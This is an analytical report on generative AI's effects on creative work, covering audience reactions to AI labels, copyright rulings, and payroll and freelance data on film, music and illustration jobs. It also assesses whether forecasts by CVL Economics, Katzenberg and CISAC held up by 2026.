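In the largest set of experiments, researchers showed stories and other writing to 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024. AI labels lowered ratings by 6.2 per cent on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Presenting the AI as more human, or as a collaborator, did not reliably reduce this penalty. *Know Your Author* (Todasco, 2026) found no penalty among 254 readers of very short stories, although they assumed that the AI had spent far less time writing. But only about 85 people saw each label, so the study could easily have missed a 6 per cent effect.

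Some effects may not show up in ratings. Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, played people instrumental pieces labelled "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI". The AI label made listeners less likely to imagine a story, even when a person had composed the piece. This could matter at a concert but make little difference to music in a lift.

### How much protection is a 6 per cent penalty?

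A small penalty can cost a producer more than it seems to. In Bakker's example of a silent-era cinema, the owner pays $1,200 a week for a film that sells $1,960 of tickets. If an AI label kept 6.2 per cent of the audience away, the cinema would take $122 less, and an owner who wanted the same profit would pay only $1,078 for the film. The studio would lose 10 per cent of its rental. Using AI would pay only if it saved more than that, which is a real hurdle for a tool that trims one department's costs but a low one for a tool that halves the budget. (Ratings are not ticket sales, so the true loss could be larger or smaller.)

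The penalty also depends on people knowing that AI made the work. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test from 2024 in which 11,123 people guessed which of 50 pictures a human had made. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6 per cent of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6 per cent of the time. Even among those most hostile to AI art, at least a third chose an AI picture as their favourite and believed a person had made it. So without labels, a preference for human work may do little to help human artists. Apple Music and Spotify introduced AI labels in 2026 but rely on record companies and distributors to declare the use of AI, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*.

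Audience objections to AI would protect some occupations much more than others. In Schomer's survey of late 2025, American viewers objected most to digital replicas of actors and to entirely synthetic actors. More were comfortable than uncomfortable with AI in visual effects, sound effects, animated illustrations and dubbing. *The Reel Deal*, an experiment with 500 people, found no bias against AI-generated film pitches, though people may react differently to finished films. Effects artists therefore can't count on audience objections to protect their jobs.

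Attitudes to AI could shift either way. Schomer found that interest in AI music fell during 2025, particularly among the young. But a later survey by the same company, covered in Music Business Worldwide's *US consumers are ‘more wary than willing’ to engage with AI*, found that 13- to 17-year-olds were more attracted to AI than repelled by it in every medium, while people aged 18 to 24 were far more negative. A preference for human-made music may also bring in little extra money. In Interspace Music's *Nordic Digital Music Survey 2026* (2026), 54 per cent wanted a subscription with only human-made music, but 21 per cent would pay extra for it.

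### Copyright and quality races

American law gives producers another reason to keep people involved, because work made by AI alone cannot be copyrighted. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in a picture that his AI system had made by itself. The Copyright Office refused, an appeals court agreed that the author must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) notes that the Court could still take up the question in a later case.

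Copyright is harder to decide when a person directs the AI closely. Jason Allen is challenging the Copyright Office's refusal to register a prize-winning picture that he made with the image generator Midjourney and then retouched. According to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), the government argued in January 2026 that the generated image itself had no copyright, and the case was still before the court in July.

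A studio that generated a whole film from prompts might therefore be unable to stop others from selling copies, which is a serious risk for a company that earns money from its characters for decades. But the studio could reduce the risk without a full crew by hiring a writer, a designer and an editor, whose contributions the law would protect. The law also does little to restrain producers who don't mind being copied, such as the makers of a betting advertisement or of thousands of rarely played songs.

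Competition on quality could preserve more jobs than copyright does. If every studio can generate a decent crowd scene, the one that hires artists to improve it may win the audience, as happened when computers became faster. Creators interviewed in New Zealand for Massey University's *Generative AI in the creative sector* said that AI saved them time but did not make them more profitable. Competition on quality would explain this, but so would clients demanding lower prices. Such competition creates work for people only as long as they can add something that AI cannot, and Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that they may lose this ability sooner than the professionals expect.

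### Which past case fits which job?

Since AI affects occupations so differently, no single past case fits them all.

| Present occupation | Closest past case | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Dubbing actors | Cinema musicians | One performance can replace local performers everywhere, and audiences come for the film |
| Rotoscope artists | Inkers | The job is mostly tracing |
| Composers of background music | Television session players | Few viewers notice the substitution |
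| Modellers and lighting artists | Clean-up artists | A new method may skip their step altogether |
| AI specialists | Projectionists | New equipment needs skilled operators until it becomes easier to use |
| Set, props and make-up crews | Stagehands in vaudeville theatres | No machine does their job, but it depends on live production |
| Star actors and singers | Early film and television stars | Audiences want a particular person, whom technology can put in more places |

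Rotoscoping is the closest match to the earlier cases. Rotoscope artists trace an actor's outline frame by frame so that others can change the background. As with inking, the people most at risk are those who do only this work. Dubbing is also a close match because it reproduces a performance rather than creating a new work. Contracts that require the star's consent do not protect the local actor who dubs the star's lines.

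The comparison for modellers and lighting artists is much less certain, because it depends on generators overcoming their problems with continuity. Background composers may do worse than the session players did. Composers were still paid when synthesizers replaced violinists, but a song generator can replace the composer as well.

Projectionists' gains from sound film began to shrink within about three years, as the equipment became simpler. The gains of people who specialize in prompting may shrink even sooner, because AI can already write prompts.

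A generated scene needs no props, so generative AI could eliminate props work even if the props department never uses it. A property master told Lees and Byrne that the department had no need for AI, which is probably true of the work itself. Cinemas that dropped their variety acts similarly no longer needed stagehands to move the scenery.

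## What had happened to creative jobs by the end of 2026?

Two well-known forecasts about AI and creative work were for 2026. In November 2023 Jeffrey Katzenberg, who used to run DreamWorks Animation, predicted that within three years an animated film would take less than a tenth of the work it once did. Two months later the consulting firm CVL Economics estimated that AI would disrupt about 204,000 American entertainment jobs by 2026. Film and music companies did cut many jobs over those years, but studios also made far fewer programmes, so it is hard to tell how many of the losses AI caused.

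### What 300 managers expected

CVL Economics surveyed 300 executives and middle managers in six American entertainment industries in late 2023 for *Future Unscripted* (2024), including 120 in film, television and animation. It asked whether AI would consolidate or replace job titles in their division over the next three years, what percentage of jobs this would affect, and which roles. CVL combined the answers with data on employment, skills and job advertisements to give each industry a "displacement score", which it used to estimate how many jobs would be affected.

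| Industry | Jobs in 2023 | Share disrupted by 2026 | Jobs disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film, television and animation | 555,000 | 21.4% | 118,500 |
| Gaming | 390,500 | 13.4% | 52,400 |
| Music and sound recording | 21,300 | 8.4% | 1,800 |
| All six industries | | | 203,800 |

A job counts as disrupted if AI affects enough of its tasks for an employer to consolidate, replace or eliminate it. If a studio merged two sound editors' jobs into one, both could count as disrupted even though only one editor had to leave. CVL writes in its conclusion that 204,000 disrupted jobs do not necessarily mean 204,000 lost jobs, but elsewhere it calls the same jobs "displaced", so people understandably read the number as a forecast of losses. The estimate covers only jobs that existed in 2023, not any that AI might create. It also leaves out freelancers, whom CVL thought especially vulnerable.

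Four organisations commissioned the work: the Animation Guild, the Concept Art Association, the National Cartoonists Society Foundation and the Human Artistry Campaign, an alliance of creative groups. All four stood to benefit from alarming numbers, and the guild would negotiate its AI terms later that year. But the answers came from managers, who may have wanted to look up to date.

Some of those answers are hard to believe. Three-quarters of the managers said AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their division, yet only a quarter of the firms had an AI programme in place, and another 47 per cent were planning or just starting one. The sample also leaned towards large firms. Half of the managers worked for companies with at least 500 employees, whereas the average American film or music workplace has about eight, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Motion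 Picture and Sound Recording Industries*.

### A tenth of what?

Katzenberg was speaking at a Bloomberg conference in Singapore on 9 November 2023. 80 Level, a website for digital artists, quotes him most fully. He said that "in the good old days" a world-class animated film took 500 artists five years. He said of films three years from then, "I don't think it will take 10 percent of that."

He did not say what "that" referred to. The headline of Bloomberg's article, which ran in Qatar's The Peninsula as *AI will cut cost of animated films by 90%, Jeff Katzenberg says* (2023), is about cost, but the quoted sentence mentions only artists and years. Cartoon Brew's *AI Will Cut Animation Labor And Production Time By 90%* applied the 90% to labour and time.

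The fairest reading to test is the mildest one, a tenth of the labour. Five hundred artists working for five years do 2,500 artist-years of work. A tenth of that is 250 artist-years, which 50 artists could do in five years or 500 artists in six months. If the crew and the schedule each shrank to a tenth, 50 artists would finish in six months, doing 25 artist-years of work, or 1 per cent of the old labour.

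On any reading, Katzenberg was forecasting labour per film, not the number of animators with jobs, which also depends on how many films studios make. By December 2024 he sounded gentler. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that AI tools had made artists more productive and were "inspiring" them. That is compatible with his forecast, since the tools might well inspire the 50 artists who kept their jobs.

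### How many jobs disappeared?

American film and music companies had 423,800 people on their payrolls in April 2023, the last month before the writers' strike, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* (2026). The preliminary figure for October 2026 is 328,400, a drop of 22.5 per cent.

This is very close to the 21.4 per cent of film, television and animation jobs that CVL expected AI to disrupt, but the match is weak evidence for the forecast. CVL counted a larger group of jobs and did not mean that all the disrupted jobs would disappear. The Bureau's total also includes cinema staff, whom generative AI hardly affects.

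Employment in film and video production peaked at 289,100 in October 2022 and had fallen 36 per cent, to 185,200, by February 2026, according to monthly figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026).

| Period | Change in production jobs | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to April 2023 | −37,300 | Studios were cutting their spending on streaming |
| April 2023 to February 2024 | −19,000 | Writers and actors went on strike, then returned |
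| February 2024 to February 2026 | −47,600 | Series kept declining, and AI tools spread |

More than a third of the loss came before either strike and within five months of ChatGPT's release, when studios had hardly begun to use generative AI. That early loss includes 35,700 jobs in January 2023 alone, a fall so sudden that a change in how the Bureau compiles the series may have contributed. The Bureau attributes the downward trend since 2023 partly to strikes. Strikes explain the losses in the summer of 2023 well, but they can't directly explain why employment began falling again after February 2024, when everybody was back at work.

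AI could have caused some of the losses in that last period. Those losses total a fifth of the production jobs that existed in February 2024, so their size alone does not rule out CVL's forecast either.

The size of the fall in production employment depends on the starting date. October 2022 was the peak of a boom. Employment had been close to 240,000 for most of the years before the pandemic, and it fell by 21 per cent from February 2016 to February 2026. *Employment for Information* (2026), an annual Bureau of Labor Statistics series that includes the self-employed, shows film and music jobs falling by 15 per cent, from 532,600 in 2022 to 453,300 in 2025, which is about the level of 2000. Some people who lost staff jobs may have become freelancers, which would make this fall smaller than the one in payrolls.

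Revisions can also make job losses look larger than they were. In December 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* (2025) put November payrolls at 392,000, but the Bureau lowered its estimates in 2026. Comparing the old figure with the latest one gives an apparent loss of 64,000 jobs in eleven months, but part of that comes from the revision.

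These payroll figures are grouped by industry, not occupation, so they do not show what happened to animators or musicians. They don't separate the heavy layoffs among Animation Guild members after 2023 from other losses, and they exclude self-employed musicians.

### Fewer series, or fewer people on each?

Dividing the change in jobs by the change in output gives a rough idea of whether AI was replacing film crews or studios were simply making less. If AI were replacing crews, labour per film or series should be falling.

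Film and video production employed an average of 280,100 people in 2022 and 193,300 in 2025, a fall of 31 per cent. The number of American streaming series fell from 539 to 414 over those years, according to a Los Angeles County study covered in *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026). Luminate's wider count of premieres fell further, by about a third.

| Measure of output | Change in output, 2022–2025 | Implied change in labour per series |
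|---|---|---|
| Streaming series | −23% | −10% |
| All premieres | −34% | +4% |

On the first measure, the decline in the number of series accounts for 90 per cent of the lost jobs, and everything else, including AI and offshoring, accounts for the other 10 per cent. On the second, American crews did slightly more work per series than before. The calculation is crude, because seasons vary in length and the same workforce also makes cinema films and commercials. But it makes it unlikely that AI had already replaced a large part of the average crew.

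The Bureau's productivity figures appear to contradict this. Output per hour in film and music rose by 21 per cent in 2023 and 6.7 per cent in 2024, so labour per unit of output fell by 23 per cent in two years. Most of that fall came in 2023, however, when strikes stopped filming while companies went on selling films and series they had already made. Output per hour had fallen by 15 per cent in 2021 for the opposite reason, as crews returned to work after the pandemic and made things that companies would sell later. The 2024 rise is harder to discount, and a few more years of figures would show whether it lasted.

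AI could also reduce employment without replacing anybody on a set. Politano notes that films and television are losing viewers to videos that ordinary users make, often with AI. Studios that lose viewers make fewer series and lay people off. Users were posting popular videos long before they had AI, so it is unclear how much of the decline AI explains.

For Politano, the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every kind of digital media, including graphic design, broadcasting and publishing, has been losing jobs while in-person entertainment has kept growing. This comparison helps to rule out a general recession as the cause, but live shows and films differ in ways other than their exposure to AI. For example, a studio can move a film's production to another country, while a theatre has to stay near its audience. Publishing lost more than 70,000 jobs in four years, but it had already been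 shrinking for decades.

### Work that left Los Angeles

Los Angeles has lost more than its share of film and television jobs. The county's industry averaged 92,454 payroll jobs in 2025, down 36.3 per cent from its 2022 peak, according to Hall. Production of cinema films there fell by 52 per cent between 2019 and 2025. The county study attributes more than three-quarters of that fall to films being made elsewhere instead. CVL Economics, which had earlier forecast that AI would disrupt Hollywood, helped to produce the study.

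Los Angeles's loss of market share is strong evidence against AI as the main cause of its lost work. A program that replaces set builders should reduce work in Atlanta and London too, leaving Los Angeles's share of production about the same. But the county's share of streaming series fell from 34.6 per cent in 2019 to 23.6 per cent in 2025. Its number of series still rose from 90 to about 98 because the total had grown.

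American employment falls when production work moves abroad, though not when it moves to Georgia. The Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink* (2026) summarises a study of this that several Hollywood unions commissioned. Among people working on the big studios' television programmes, the share on programmes shot at least partly in the United States fell from 86 to 58 per cent. If the total number of people had stayed the same, that shift alone would have removed about a third of the American work. Part of the shift may predate 2022, and the unions have long campaigned for subsidies to keep filming at home. But they were also campaigning against AI, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the move abroad relative to the threat from AI.

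Filming in Los Angeles was still declining in 2026. Scripted productions shot in the county had already dropped from 228 in 2022 to 157 in 2024 (TheWrap, *Scripted Los Angeles Film and TV Production Dropped 14% in 2024*). In the third quarter of 2026, crews worked 4,171 days on location, 4.8 per cent fewer than a year earlier and nearly 29 per cent below the five-year average (Fuster, 2026, *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3*).

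The details point to costs and subsidies as the cause. California had expanded its tax credits, and productions that received them did 40 per cent of the scripted location filming that quarter, twice their share a year earlier. Shoot days for television comedies rose from 79 to 193. A subsidy could hardly have brought those crews back so quickly if studios no longer needed them. According to Fuster (2026), in *Los Angeles On-Location Production Sinks 12% Despite New Tax Credits*, filming fell by 12 per cent in the second quarter mainly because reality television was leaving. Reality programmes depend on filming real people, so they are among the programmes AI seems least likely to replace.

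Mergers add to the losses. Another study covered by Hall found that Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery put about 6,000 jobs at risk worldwide, some 2,500 of them in Greater Los Angeles. Many of these are corporate and technology jobs, and a merged company needs only one accounts department whether or not it uses AI. If Skydance also adopts AI, as David Ellison plans, outsiders will find it very hard to tell which layoffs were due to the merger and which to AI.

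### What happened to illustrators and other freelancers?

The best evidence that AI takes creative work comes from freelance websites, where clients advertise small jobs such as designing a logo or a book cover. Researchers can see how many jobs clients post each week and know when each AI tool came out. They can also compare work that AI does well with work it can't do, which is much harder in a film studio.

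*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites a study by Demirci and colleagues (2025), which found that advertisements for writing and coding jobs fell by 21 per cent relative to more manual work after generative AI tools appeared. Advertisements for image-creation jobs fell by 17 per cent.

To see what such a figure means, suppose clients used to post 100 image jobs and 100 manual jobs a week, and later posted 75 and 90. As in Koenig's study of television stations, the comparison group, here manual jobs, shows what would have happened anyway, so image jobs would have fallen only to 90 without AI. The researchers would attribute the 17 per cent gap between 90 and 75 to AI. The method fails if something else reduced demand for images alone. It also exaggerates the effect if clients spent what they saved on images on more manual work.

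Freelancers lost income as well as job advertisements. The same review cites Hui and colleagues (2024), who found that image generators significantly reduced employment and earnings among freelancers in artistic occupations. Highly rated freelancers suffered too. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which the most experienced did no better than the rest and may have done worst. The best freelancers tend to charge the most, so clients save the most by replacing them, which may explain why the results differ from what superstar theory would suggest. The best session drummers also lost work to drum machines, despite their fame.

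A fall of 17 per cent is serious but much smaller than the loss in Washington's film-only cinemas, where 90 per cent of musicians lost their jobs. The 17 per cent figure probably understates the effect by 2026, because image generators have improved greatly since the period these studies cover. It may also not apply to studio work. Clients on these websites want one picture quickly, and Teutloff and colleagues (2025) found, in another study in the review, that demand fell most for short jobs. Film studios hire artists for months and need their drawings to be consistent throughout.

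Artists report wider damage. In a survey of roughly 360 people for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), 61 per cent said AI had disrupted their employment or business. Some now record themselves working to prove that their pictures are their own. The 61 per cent is a poor estimate of how many artists lost work to AI, because people angry about AI may have been more likely to take part, and artists who lose a client seldom know why. It is, however, consistent with the direction of the website studies' findings.

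*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh who work for clients abroad. Of the 11 in design and media, ten used AI and seven said it was replacing human work. Mostafizur Rahman, a graphic designer, said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI could make one in 15 minutes at most. Three eight-hour days are 96 times as long as 15 minutes, so clients would have to order about a hundred times as many logos to keep the same number of designers busy. Clients who can generate a logo themselves may also not hire a designer at all.

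### Beginners and new jobs

CVL expected entry-level jobs to be the most vulnerable, which would also leave fewer people to fill senior posts ten or twenty years later. The freelance studies only partly support this. Teutloff and colleagues found that in fields where AI assists people, such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled workers and fell for novices. In fields where AI can do the work itself, experience offered little protection. Being junior may therefore put a film assistant at more of a disadvantage than an illustrator, since junior and senior illustrators are both losing clients.

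Official unemployment figures would not show a collapse in hiring of beginners. The Bureau's unemployment rate for film and music covers people who previously worked in the industry, so it leaves out film-school graduates who never get a first job. The rate is also erratic. It jumped from 7.9 per cent in July 2026 to 19.3 per cent in October, while payrolls hardly changed. The household survey behind it includes few film workers, and many of them work only part of the year, so the jump is weak evidence of any effect from AI.

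AI has created some work. Most of the managers in CVL's survey said it had already led to new job titles in their organisations, but CVL did not find out how many people held them. Only about one in twenty of the people who worked on Coca-Cola's AI-generated Christmas commercial was an AI specialist. The growing demand for skilled machine-learning programmers is better documented, but few illustrators can do that job, just as few cinema pianists could become sound engineers.

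Other growth in Los Angeles has less to do with AI. The county study found that 67 of the 114 creator, podcast and digital media companies it examined were based there, and the county wants to train workers to make "micro dramas", very short series for phones. The county's share of American films with budgets under $20 million rose from 8.3 per cent in 2019–2021 to 12.3 per cent in 2022–2025. These productions use the same kinds of crew as larger ones but can afford far fewer people.

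### Were the forecasts right?

CVL's forecast can't be tested as written because nobody counted disrupted jobs. The firm could have gone back to the same 300 managers in late 2026 and asked how many jobs they had merged, replaced or eliminated because of AI. Payroll figures can't replace that count because they don't show which jobs changed completely but survived, and payroll losses also include jobs that moved to Canada.

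The forecast has little support if it is read as saying that AI would eliminate about 204,000 jobs. Politano counted total losses of about that size across creative industries, but many of the film losses came too early for AI to have caused them or followed the decline in series, and publishing was already shrinking. The managers may also have been wrong about who was most at risk. About a third of those in film and television expected AI to displace sound editors and 3D modellers, while only 15 per cent expected this for illustrators and animators. The clearest measured losses since then have been in illustration, although these were among freelancers, whom the forecast left out.

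Katzenberg was wrong about the date. The closest test of his claim is *Critterz*, the animated feature that OpenAI supported. Its producers announced their plans almost two years after he spoke and had every reason to sound ambitious, but they hoped only to make the film in a quarter of the usual time, for about a seventh of what a big studio would spend. A much smaller crew could still have brought the labour below a tenth of the usual amount. But Katzenberg's forecast was about "world-class" films, and the planned budget would be modest for a film that needed to match *Toy Story 5*.

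He could reply that he was describing films that studios would start in November 2026, which nobody could have finished yet. If 50 artists can now make a world-class film in a few years, the first such films may not be released until the end of the decade, and his forecast might then look early rather than wrong. Even then, jobs data could not show whether he was right. A proper test would compare the crew lists of similar films.

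A third forecast still has two years left. CISAC, an international confederation of societies that collect royalties for more than five million creators, commissioned it from the consulting firm PMP Strategy. *Global economic study shows human creators' future at risk from generative AI* (2024) estimates that 24 per cent of music creators' revenue and 21 per cent of film and television creators' revenue will be at risk by 2028. Music creators would lose €4 billion in 2028 and €10 billion over five years.

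PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024) compares music creators' future income with what they would earn if generative AI did not exist. If the forecast loss of €4 billion is 24 per cent of the total, they would earn about €13 billion in 2028 instead of nearly €17 billion. If they earned €12 billion when the study came out, their income could rise every year and the forecast could still be right. Nobody can observe what they would have earned without AI, so even in 2028 judging the forecast will depend on an estimate.

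PMP's estimate also rests on judgement. Complete Music Update reports that the firm interviewed or held workshops with just over 50 people in the industry. The estimate also assumes that regulation would not change, as Music Week's *CISAC* explains. If governments make AI companies pay for training and composers' incomes then hold up, that would not show the forecast was wrong. Roberto Neri, who heads a British songwriters' organisation, was already saying in 2024 that songwriters "face losing nearly a quarter of their income", without mentioning these caveats.

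Music libraries, which sell ready-made tracks to film-makers and advertisers, are the part of the forecast most worth watching. PMP expects AI music to take about 60 per cent of their revenue by 2028. AI tracks have had few listeners on Deezer so far, but people there choose songs for themselves. An advertiser who needs 30 seconds of cheerful guitar has much less reason to care who wrote it, and the libraries' accounts could show a fall in sales well before 2028.
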